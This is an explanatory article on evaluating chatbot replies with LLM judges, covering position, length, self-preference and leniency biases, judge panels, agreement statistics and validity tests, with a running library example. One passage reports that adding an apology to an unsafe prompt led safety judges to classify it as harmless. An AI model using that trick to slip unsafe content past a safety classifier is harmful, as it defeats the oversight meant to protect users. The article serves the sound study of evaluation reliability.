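With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Giving it a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. For a reply about a lost card, the library's judge should therefore see the question, the reply and the paragraph of the rules on lost cards, and the librarians must check that it is the right paragraph. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88. Kumar and colleagues set numerical targets for their predictions before running the experiments, and the results met only 32 of the 81 targets tested, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

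Showing the judge a reference answer helps most when the judge couldn't have answered the question itself. *No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper, tests this with 1,200 human-graded responses, some to finance questions such as how three methods of reporting ownership between companies differ. According to OwnYourAI's *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a vendor's summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer. Good references written by people greatly improved the judges' agreement with human graders. A reference from the judge's own model would help less, since it would probably contain the same mistakes.

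References can also make a judge less precise. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge a correct summary of a news article alongside the article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. An article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge presumably mistook harmless differences from the reference for errors. The reference helped when a question had a single answer, such as a library's opening hours.

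### Training a judge on human grades

If prompting isn't enough, a team can train the judge on its raters' grades. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tested a cheap way to do this, called soft prompt tuning. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors in front of the text:

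(p₁, …, p₃₂, e₁, …, eₙ)

Here e₁ to eₙ come from the rubric and the item to be graded. The vectors p₁ to p₃₂ don't correspond to any words, and they start out either random or copied from a short instruction. Training adjusts only these vectors to make the raters' grade the most probable output.

The researchers trained four small open models on 9,615 chatbot replies in online shopping conversations. Three people had graded each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. On new replies, the tuned judges agreed with people better than the untuned ones in all 12 combinations of model and criterion. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 beat two commercial judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three criteria.

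That comparison is biased in favour of training, because the commercial judges received only a short rubric and the researchers chose the better of two tuned versions using the test results. Giving the untuned Qwen model the full guideline written for the human raters raised its agreement on toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (negative values are worse than chance). It therefore makes sense to give a judge the raters' own instructions before training anything.

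The untuned judges' failures help show what training teaches. On this toxicity scale 5 meant harmless, but Llama 3.1 8B partly applied it in reverse, and reversing its grades raised its agreement from −0.539 to 0.391. Other models gave nearly everything a 1 or a 2. A trained judge can learn the direction of the scale, where the raters draw the line between a 3 and a 4, and how heavily they weigh one fault against another. Some of this learning is general, since judges trained on the shopping replies also improved on a separate set of toxic statements, although the best reached only 0.619 there. The rest is specific to one group of raters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges trained on human grades inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies.

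If three librarians never give a 5 to a reply without a greeting, a judge trained on their grades may learn the same rule, even though the rubric doesn't mention it. Training can even make the rubric unnecessary. When researchers removed the written instructions from the larger Qwen model, it agreed with people slightly better than before, possibly because the researchers also changed how they read off its grade. Its grading standard was then contained in 32 vectors that nobody can read. Revising the rubric's text would have no effect on such a judge, so librarians who wanted to change its standard would have to grade new examples and retrain it.

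Training may also correct the spread of a judge's scores without making them agree much better with people's. For Mukherjee and colleagues' judges of health advice, training tripled the spread of scores, which had been much narrower than people's. But the scores' correlation with people's, which doesn't depend on spread, rose only from 0.081 to about 0.13. The researchers found that at most 3.5% of the change in scores moved them towards people's. Some of the rest exaggerated differences between the judges' original scores, and most of it reshuffled the scores without bringing them closer to people's or to the original ones.

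### Position bias

A judge comparing two answers may prefer one because of where it appears in the prompt. The effect is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey. A simple model shows why:

ln(P₁ / P₂) = q₁ − q₂ + b

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the judge picks the first or the second answer, q₁ and q₂ are the answers' qualities, and b is the position bias. Suppose b is −1, which favours the second answer. If the answers are equally good, the judge picks the first only 27% of the time. If the first is better by 3 units, the judge still picks it 88% of the time, compared with 95% without the bias.

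To test a judge for position bias, you can run a hundred pairs of answers in both orders and count how often the answer shown first wins. An unbiased judge will pick it half the time, because each answer is shown first once. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran this test on 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off from half by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Small, cheap models generally did worst, and models from the same family could differ widely, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points.

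The direction of position bias can vary even for a single model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 329 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on news summaries, and in 273 of those the model chose whichever summary came second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction developed on one task may therefore worsen the bias on another.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves close pairs undecided. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the order effect as a separate term, much like b above, and then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the corrected verdicts closer to people's preferences.

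### Length and style

Judges also tend to favour long, polished answers. One likely reason is that longer answers are often better, so a model trained on people's preferences may have learned to reward length itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* notes that judges may also favour an answer with references, even when the references are fabricated.

*Reliability without Validity* measures this bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. This is easy to compute, but it also counts cases where the longer answer deserved to win. A cleaner test changes the length without changing the content. The librarians could take 50 replies, add two sentences to each that repeat its content, and have the judge grade both versions. Any average increase in the grade would be due to the padding. They could test for a bias toward citations in the same way,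 by adding an invented source to each reply.

Published measurements of judge bias go out of date as models change. In *Language Model Council* (2024), where 20 models judged one another, the average judge scored 0.50 on the paper's measure of length bias. Counting only the verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped lowered this to 0.32, so removing position bias also reduced length bias. Analysts can also instruct the judge to ignore length, or estimate how often each system would win if all answers were equally long. Both methods can overcorrect, because a longer answer may contain something the user needed.

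### Self-preference

A judge may also grade text from its own model or model family too generously. Researchers have proposed two main causes. One is familiarity, since a model can easily predict phrasing like its own and may reward text for being predictable. The other is labeling, since a judge may favor text that carries the name of its own model or family.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of authorship labels from that of writing style by having judges grade choices rather than prose, so that style could not reveal the author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

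Hiding the author's name should therefore help, but it may not be enough with ordinary prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. Style may be the cause. But Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured health advice from their own model families, so a team can't assume that the bias is present or absent.

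A fairer test of self-preference compares the scores different judges give to identical answers. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer proves little, because that answer may really be the best. Suppose the library's chatbot runs on model A, and A, as a judge, gives its replies 4.4 on average where judges from other companies give 4.0. If A also scores other chatbots 0.3 higher than they do, only the remaining 0.1 is self-preference. The comparison average must leave out A's own scores. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that including them in a panel of five would shrink the measured bias by a fifth. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests another comparison, between how much a judge favours its own wrong answers and how much it favours equally wrong ones from a similar model.

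Using a judge from a different model family only partly remedies this bias, since work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges also favour models that behave like them, regardless of who made those models. References written by people can also reduce the bias, according to OwnYourAI's summary of *No Free Labels*.

### Leniency

For most practical purposes, a judge's most serious fault is passing bad work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours grading the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

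Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. In a sample of 1,000 pieces, 925 of them valid, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would pass 888 valid pieces and 56 invalid ones. It would report that 94.4% are valid, which is less than two points too high. The judge would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a program that passed everything unread.

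The study's name for this pattern, "agreeableness", doesn't explain it. The pattern may arise partly because faults are harder to find than merits. To reject feedback that reads well, a judge has to work out what the pupil's code does, what the pupil intended, and whether the diagnosis and the proposed fix are both right.

Leniency isn't universal. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, often because it wanted more detail than the human graders did. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, on exam answers that most but not all judges agreed about, every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong answer accepted, while every mistake by GPT-5.5 was a right answer refused. (Another Gemini model had written the answers, so self-preference may have played a part.)

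The librarians can test the judge for leniency with replies they have already marked as failing. They need at least about 50, and if real failures are rare they can plant errors, such as a wrong closing time. They should report the share of bad replies caught and the share of good replies passed separately. A stricter, more detailed prompt may help, but it usually makes the judge fail some good replies. In the Singapore study, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

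### Panels of judges

Since single judges are unreliable, many teams average the scores of several. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has error variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0, as it is when the errors are independent, averaging three judges cuts the error variance to a third of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging three judges cuts it only to two thirds, and adding more judges never brings it below half. Averaging also doesn't correct the scores if all the judges are too lenient.

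In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, averaging three different models reduced the deviation from people's sentiment and toxicity ratings by 35% to 37%. Fully independent errors would have reduced it by about 42%, so the models' errors were mostly independent. But in the Singapore study, a majority vote of 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges passed the same bad items.

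Jain and colleagues did better than a majority vote by failing any piece of feedback that at least four of the 14 judges rejected. This rule caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback but passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the researchers had repaired badly formatted verdicts. They needed human grades to choose the threshold of four. Using human grades to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but this corrects only the estimated share and doesn't identify which pieces of feedback were invalid.

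Agreement among the judges on a panel is not evidence that they are right. Mukherjee and colleagues, working on Indian languages, found that judges agreed with one another more than with people. Scores for whether an answer was acceptable as language had an average correlation of 0.356 between two judges, 0.357 between two people, and 0.207 between a judge and a person. The researchers suggest that judges share blind spots because their makers train them on overlapping text and by similar methods.

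They also measured how much a larger panel would help. They compared panels of up to five judges, and separately a third human rater, with the average of two human raters. The table's correlations are approximate conversions of the angles reported in the paper. The column for an unlimited panel is an extrapolation.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited panel | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
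| Meets checkable requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Free of hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Where the requirements were checkable, two judges were enough to outperform a single person. On the other two criteria, which the paper classes as subjective, even an unlimited number of these judges would fall slightly short of one person, and averaging several people's ratings would widen the gap. The five judges included GPT-4 and other models that are no longer the strongest, so a newer panel might do better.

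Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Among the judges of health advice, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. The librarians can check their own panel by counting the replies that they failed but every judge passed.

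## Measuring how far the judge agrees with people

The librarians could test their judge for length bias and leniency because researchers had already described those faults. Comparing its grades with human grades can also reveal faults that nobody has described yet, because anything that makes the judge grade differently lowers the agreement. The result depends on which items they compare, who graded them and how they measure agreement.

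### Setting up the test

The test must use replies that were not used to build the judge, so the librarians draw new ones at random from a month's traffic. Three librarians grade each reply under the frozen rubric, without seeing the judge's scores or one another's grades. If they change the judge's prompt after seeing the result, they need new replies for the next test.

The librarians also need to measure how well they agree with one another on the same replies, so that they can compare the judge's agreement with their own. Suppose two librarians typically reach 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that reaches only 0.55 with a single librarian falls well short. If the librarians also reach only 0.55 with one another, the judge agrees with each of them as well as they agree among themselves, and the rubric probably needs work before the judge does. The comparison should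 pair the judge with one librarian at a time, because the majority grade of three librarians is more consistent than any one librarian's, and comparing the judge with it would make the judge look better.

A random sample of replies gives an estimate of agreement that is right on average but can be far off when the sample is small. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, accept some bias in exchange for a smaller typical error. They have several other models score every item, which is cheap, and calculate how well the judge agrees with those models overall. They then draw 20 random subsets, each as large as the budget for human grading allows, and keep the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure. People grade only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a single random subset, and reaching the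 same accuracy took 32.5% fewer human grades.

The method works only if a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people. That is doubtful where models tend to miss the same things. The library also uses its random sample to correct its monthly pass rate, which is a second reason to keep sampling at random.

### One hundred answers

Suppose the test covers 100 answers, and the librarians' verdict on each is the majority of their three grades.

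| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians pass | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Librarians fail | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the librarians agree on 67 + 17 = 84 answers. But two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. If the judge passed 80% of the answers at random, it would pass 56 of the 70 that the librarians passed and fail 6 of the 30 that they failed. Chance agreement is therefore 62%. Cohen's kappa removes it:

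κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.58

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's agreement is 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 38. A program that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the librarians 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa is a fairer summary than percent agreement, but it still combines two different mistakes: failing good answers and passing bad ones. The judge fails only 3 of the 70 answers that the librarians passed (4%), but it passes 13 of the 30 that they failed (43%). If the library used this judge to screen replies, nearly half of the bad ones would reach borrowers. If the 3 and the 13 were swapped, with the librarians' totals unchanged, agreement would still be 84% and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.65, but the judge would catch 27 of the 30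 bad replies and block 13 good ones. A library worried about wrong advice would much prefer this second judge, for a reason that can't be seen from either agreement or kappa.

Another reason to report the two error rates separately is that agreement and kappa both depend on how common bad replies are, so either can mislead when compared across months or datasets. Suppose the chatbot improves until the librarians would fail only 10% of its replies, while the judge still passes 43% of the bad ones and fails 4% of the good ones. Agreement rises to 92% and kappa falls to 0.54, although the judge has not changed.

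A test of 100 answers is also imprecise. The 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.39 to 0.77. Because only 30 of the answers are bad, the share of bad answers that the judge passes could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Grading more good answers would barely narrow that range.

### Measures for scores and for several raters

Kappa compares two graders and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 would count the same as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

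α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled the grades among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing grades, and it can give large differences more weight than small ones.

Researchers often report a correlation for numerical scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order. A judge that scores every reply exactly one point higher than human raters do would have a perfect correlation with them on both measures. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores would show that the judge scores too high.

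*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a small blind test in which nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 without seeing the judges' scores. The correlation between any two people's scores averaged 0.967, which is unusually high for this kind of grading. LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the people's average and were 23 points too high. Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.340 and were about 10 points too high. Yet when the judges graded each answer three times, LLaMA gave the same score every time for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Both judges are small, old models, and an even older one wrote the answers, so we can learn little about current judges from these figures. The results still show why a team can't use repeat runs in place of a comparison with people.

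### Agreement on answers and agreement on rankings

A judge that misgrades many single answers can still rank systems correctly. Suppose the library is choosing between two chatbots, and the librarians would pass 70% of chatbot A's replies and 80% of chatbot B's. If the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the rates in the table, its pass rate for a chatbot is

j = 0.43 + 0.52h

where h is the librarians' pass rate. It therefore passes 80% of A's replies and 85% of B's. B's lead shrinks from ten points to five, but B still wins, because the judge's mistakes affect both chatbots alike.

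The ranking goes wrong when the judge's mistakes favour one chatbot. Suppose instead that the librarians would pass only 65% of B's replies, but B's bad replies are fluent enough that the judge passes 70% of them. The judge now passes 87% of B's replies and 80% of A's, so the library buys the worse chatbot. A correct ranking depends less on how many mistakes the judge makes than on whether it makes them at similar rates for every system.

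To test a judge's rankings, the librarians need people to grade replies from several systems. They can then rank the systems once by the human grades and once by the judge's. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in the opposite order. Six chatbots form 15 pairs, so if one pair is reversed, tau is 14/15 − 1/15, or 0.87. Even with a tau this high, the reversed pair may well be the two best chatbots, which are the only ones the library would consider buying.

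The measure of agreement should therefore depend on the decision being made. For blocking a reply or grading a pupil's essay, the judge must agree with people on single answers, and the two error rates should be measured separately. For choosing between chatbots, it must rank the serious candidates in the right order. A published pass rate can be accurate even if the judge makes mistakes on single answers, as long as the library knows the judge's average error and corrects for it.

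### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* measured agreement on a much larger scale, using 21 judges from nine developers and about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chat answers that experts had voted on, JudgeBench 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table gives the range across the judges and the average gap between raw agreement and kappa.

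| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.8% to 85.1% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 |
| JudgeBench | 64.5% to 96.4% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench | 82.9% to 95.6% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 |

The paper attributes the large gap on MT-Bench to chance agreement, and concludes that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But under its own formula, with three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The paper excluded comparisons that people had called a tie when it calculated raw agreement, but apparently kept them for kappa. A kappa of 0.51 implies about 67% agreement with ties included, which is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023. The usual 85% figure therefore overstates a judge's ability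 mainly because it excludes close calls, and only partly because it includes chance agreement.

The judges' ranking also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 finished in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement is probably noise, since the kappas of all 21 judges fall within 0.14 of one another on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But the benchmarks also measure different abilities. MT-Bench tests whether a judge can predict which answer experts will like, while JudgeBench tests whether it can identify the correct one. A library that wants its chatbot to state the rules correctly would learn little from a judge's rank on MT-Bench.

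Higher repeatability did not mean better judging. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the worst position bias, was also the most repeatable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 across repeated gradings of the same MT-Bench items. It reversed 19% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had high repeatability, at 0.988, but reversed 12% of its verdicts. High repeatability was to be expected because the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero.

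These tests took place in March and April 2026 with one English prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could. Newer judges, or the same ones with reasoning on, might score differently. The paper's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is to report kappa or alpha, swap the order of the answers, repeat the run at least three times and use at least two benchmarks of different kinds.

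### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one based on the raters themselves. A judge passes if it represents the group of raters about as well as its individual members do. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

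1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining raters. For pass or fail grades, this is the share of them who gave the same grade as the judge. Do the same for the rater you left out.
3. Calculate two shares. The first, ρᶠ, is the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out rater does. The second, ρʰ, is the share on which the left-out rater matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
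4. Choose a margin, ε, to allow for the judge's lower cost. Then use a paired t-test to check whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε by more than luck would explain. If so, the judge beats that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a stricter threshold for significance, because several tests give the judge several chances of a lucky win.
6. Calculate the winning rate, ω, which is the share of raters that the judge beats. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

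Suppose that on 100 replies, the judge and the left-out librarian match the other two equally well 80 times. The judge is closer 8 times, and the librarian is closer 12 times. Then ρᶠ is 0.88 and ρʰ is 0.92. The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.045, so with a margin of 0.2 the test statistic is

t = (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.045 ≈ −3.6

This is a clear win for the judge, even though the librarian was closer more often. With a margin of 0.1, t is only −1.3 and the judge doesn't win. Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 when the raters were experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. A judge can therefore fall further short of an expert than of a crowd worker and still pass.

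They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, the judges passed the test in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. All six passed for star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed for summaries or for chat comparisons from MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the other experts at least as well as the left-out expert did on 77% of items, on average, yet it beat none of the three experts. Ties count for both sides, so the experts' own figure can be even higher. Each item also had only about two grades, so leaving out one expert usually left just one for comparison, which may have contributed to the result. Adding four graded examples to the prompt let two of the judges pass for summaries.

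A later version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results for newer models. It is designed for cases where different people grade different items, as often happens in crowdsourcing. The researchers draw three human grades for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, then replace one of the three with the judge's grade and calculate alpha again. The judge passes if they can be confident that disagreement (1 minus alpha) has grown by less than 10%. For example, experts grading summaries had an alpha of 0.60, so a judge would fail if it lowered alpha by 0.04 or more. GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54 and failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65.

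Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The researchers could check the test itself on one set of simple images, because they knew the true labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is good evidence for the test, although most judging tasks have no true label to check against.

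### What a pass licenses

A pass supports only the claim that, for this rubric, these items and this group of raters, another grade from the judge is about as useful as another grade from a member of the group. Calderon and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers whose judge passes can confidently rely on its grades.

Passing the test doesn't show that the judge can find bad work. Suppose three librarians agree perfectly on 100 replies and fail 8 of them. A program that passes every reply ties with each librarian on 92 replies and loses on 8. With a margin of 0.2, it beats all three and passes the original test without catching any bad replies. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for such unbalanced grades, and anyone whose raters pass nearly everything needs to use it. The later version of the test would reject the program, because it uses alpha, which corrects for chance,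 and sets the margin to zero when people agree perfectly.

How hard the test is to pass also depends on the raters. A team could make it easier by recruiting careless raters, so anyone reporting a pass should state who the raters were and how well they agreed. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge giving random grades starts to pass once the raters' alpha falls below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. Five of their own datasets, all comparisons or ratings of generated images, video or speech, fell below 0.2. If the raters and the judge share a bias, such as favoring polite but wrong replies, comparing them will not reveal it.

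Both tests favour judges that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail grades, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict. When Omar and colleagues simulated raters from two groups with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If the library wants its judge to reflect both librarians' and borrowers' views, it should run the test separately within each group.

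Finally, a pass applies only to the version of the judge that was tested and the kind of reply it graded. A team that tests its judge once and then publishes the judge's scores has still replaced its human raters, though with better justification than most teams that do so.

### Whether equal scores measure the same thing

Even a judge that agrees with people perfectly may be grading something different from what they graded. Suppose the chatbot's bad replies happen to be mostly short. A judge that passed any reply over a certain length could produce exactly the four numbers in the table of 100 answers, although the librarians graded whether the replies were right. If an update then made all the replies longer, the judge would pass nearly everything.

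Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, develop this objection using measurement theory, which social scientists created to check measurements of abstract concepts. Agreement with human grades is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that two measurements of the same concept move together. The theory has other requirements, and researchers seldom test judges for them:

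- **Content validity.** The score covers everything that matters. A correctness score for library replies should reflect an invented fee as well as a wrong opening time.
- **Discriminant validity.** The score doesn't pick up something else, such as length or politeness.
- **Predictive validity.** The score predicts results in the world, such as whether the borrower got a new card.
- **Consequential validity.** Using the score has acceptable effects. If developers tune a chatbot to please the judge, for instance, its replies might grow longer and no more accurate.

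A judge's written explanation may sound plausible without describing how the judge reached its grade. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models confused separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and others in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt led safety judges to classify it as harmless. The safety judges had apparently learned to recognise the style of a safe exchange, which usually accompanies safety but doesn't guarantee it.

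Human raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy, and their instructions are often vague. Chehbouni and colleagues point this out and argue that agreement with such grades therefore proves even less. Their example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Its raters saw five summaries at a time and graded fluency from 1 to 5 by the quality of the individual sentences. One later study had the judge grade summaries one at a time from 1 to 3, with spelling and word choice among the criteria. Another gave the judge no definition of fluency. A high correlation between those judges and the raters would be hard to interpret, because they weren't given the same task.

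How much this matters depends on what the grade is for. If the library wants to know which replies borrowers prefer, the borrowers' own grades measure that very closely, and a judge that predicts them well provides most of what the library needs. If it wants to know which replies are correct, both the librarians and the judge can be wrong, so agreement between them doesn't prove the grade is right. Human error therefore doesn't make the judge more reliable, but it does mean that people's grades need the same checks.

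The librarians can adapt their padding test for length bias by adding spelling mistakes to 50 correct replies without changing any facts. The judge grades both versions of each reply for correctness. Two groups of librarians do the same grading, but each group sees only one version of each reply. If the judge's grades fall and the librarians' don't, the judge is partly grading spelling, even if the two agreed well before. If both fall, the rubric needs to separate correctness from presentation, and the librarians need to regrade the test replies before using them to evaluate the judge further.

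## Deciding which criteria the judge may grade

The library's rubric might cover whether a reply is correct, complete, polite and fair to every borrower. A judge could grade politeness as well as any librarian and still be useless at grading fairness, and a single agreement figure for the whole rubric would hide this. The librarians therefore have to decide separately for each criterion whether the judge may grade it.

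In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 models repeat the human grading of 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on one test of instruction following and −0.24 on a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety. Models sometimes refused to grade sensitive items, and the researchers filled the gaps with random grades. This can't explain the negative kappa, because random grades pull kappa towards zero, not below it. On numerical scales, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts.

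In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with the LLM judge 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement also depended on which quality of the answers they were comparing. The models in both studies are obsolete, but newer judges are just as uneven.

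### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected 524 questions that Rwandan community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. Five language models and local clinicians wrote about 3,000 answers to these questions. Six other Rwandan clinicians graded the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two of the six graded each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than a point apart.

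Five LLM judges graded the same answers, using the full rubric and four graded examples. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score change when an answer is one standard deviation longer. A value of 1 would mean length has no effect.

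| Grader | Criteria with equivalent scores | Usual error | Effect of length on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 | mixed | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | too harsh on 8 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | too lenient on 8 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | mixed | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | | | 1.20 |

Claude came closest to the clinicians overall, but it favoured long answers far more than they did, even though the prompt told every judge to ignore length. The effect also showed up in the scores for individual criteria, where all the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content but not about missing content. A single criterion for "completeness" would not have revealed this difference.

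Every judge failed at grading demographic bias. The judges gave nearly all the answers full marks for avoiding it, while the clinicians marked some down. Scores this uniform can't be used to find the biased answers or estimate how many there are. The judges did better at grading whether an answer suited local conditions in Rwanda, so a general lack of information about the country doesn't explain the failure. They may have missed the bias, or they may have applied the criterion more narrowly than the clinicians did.

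Claude matched the clinicians on four criteria, but the test compared average scores, which can match even when individual grades don't. Across all criteria, the mean kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. The result supports using Claude to estimate an average on those four criteria, but not to decide which individual answers a health worker may see.

Combining the judges helped little. A panel with equal weights was equivalent to the clinicians on one criterion. A weighted panel was equivalent on five, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the clinicians' scores. The language of the answers also mattered. On the 108 questions graded in Kinyarwanda, the average distance from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, and shrank for GPT-OSS.

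These results look much worse than OpenAI's results for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. To explain the difference, Williams and colleagues point to HealthBench's case-specific, yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer names a drug and its dose. These require less judgment than a 1 to 5 grade for "alignment with medical consensus". The two studies also used different answers, judges and tests of equivalence, so the criteria may explain only part of the gap. Including Rwandan clinical guidelines in the prompt might also have helped the judges.

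Judges can do well in medicine when they have something definite to check. According to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini's grades for summaries of patients' records had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human evaluators, and each evaluation took 22 seconds. A judge can check a summary against the record, but no document lists the ways advice might be unfair to a group of patients.

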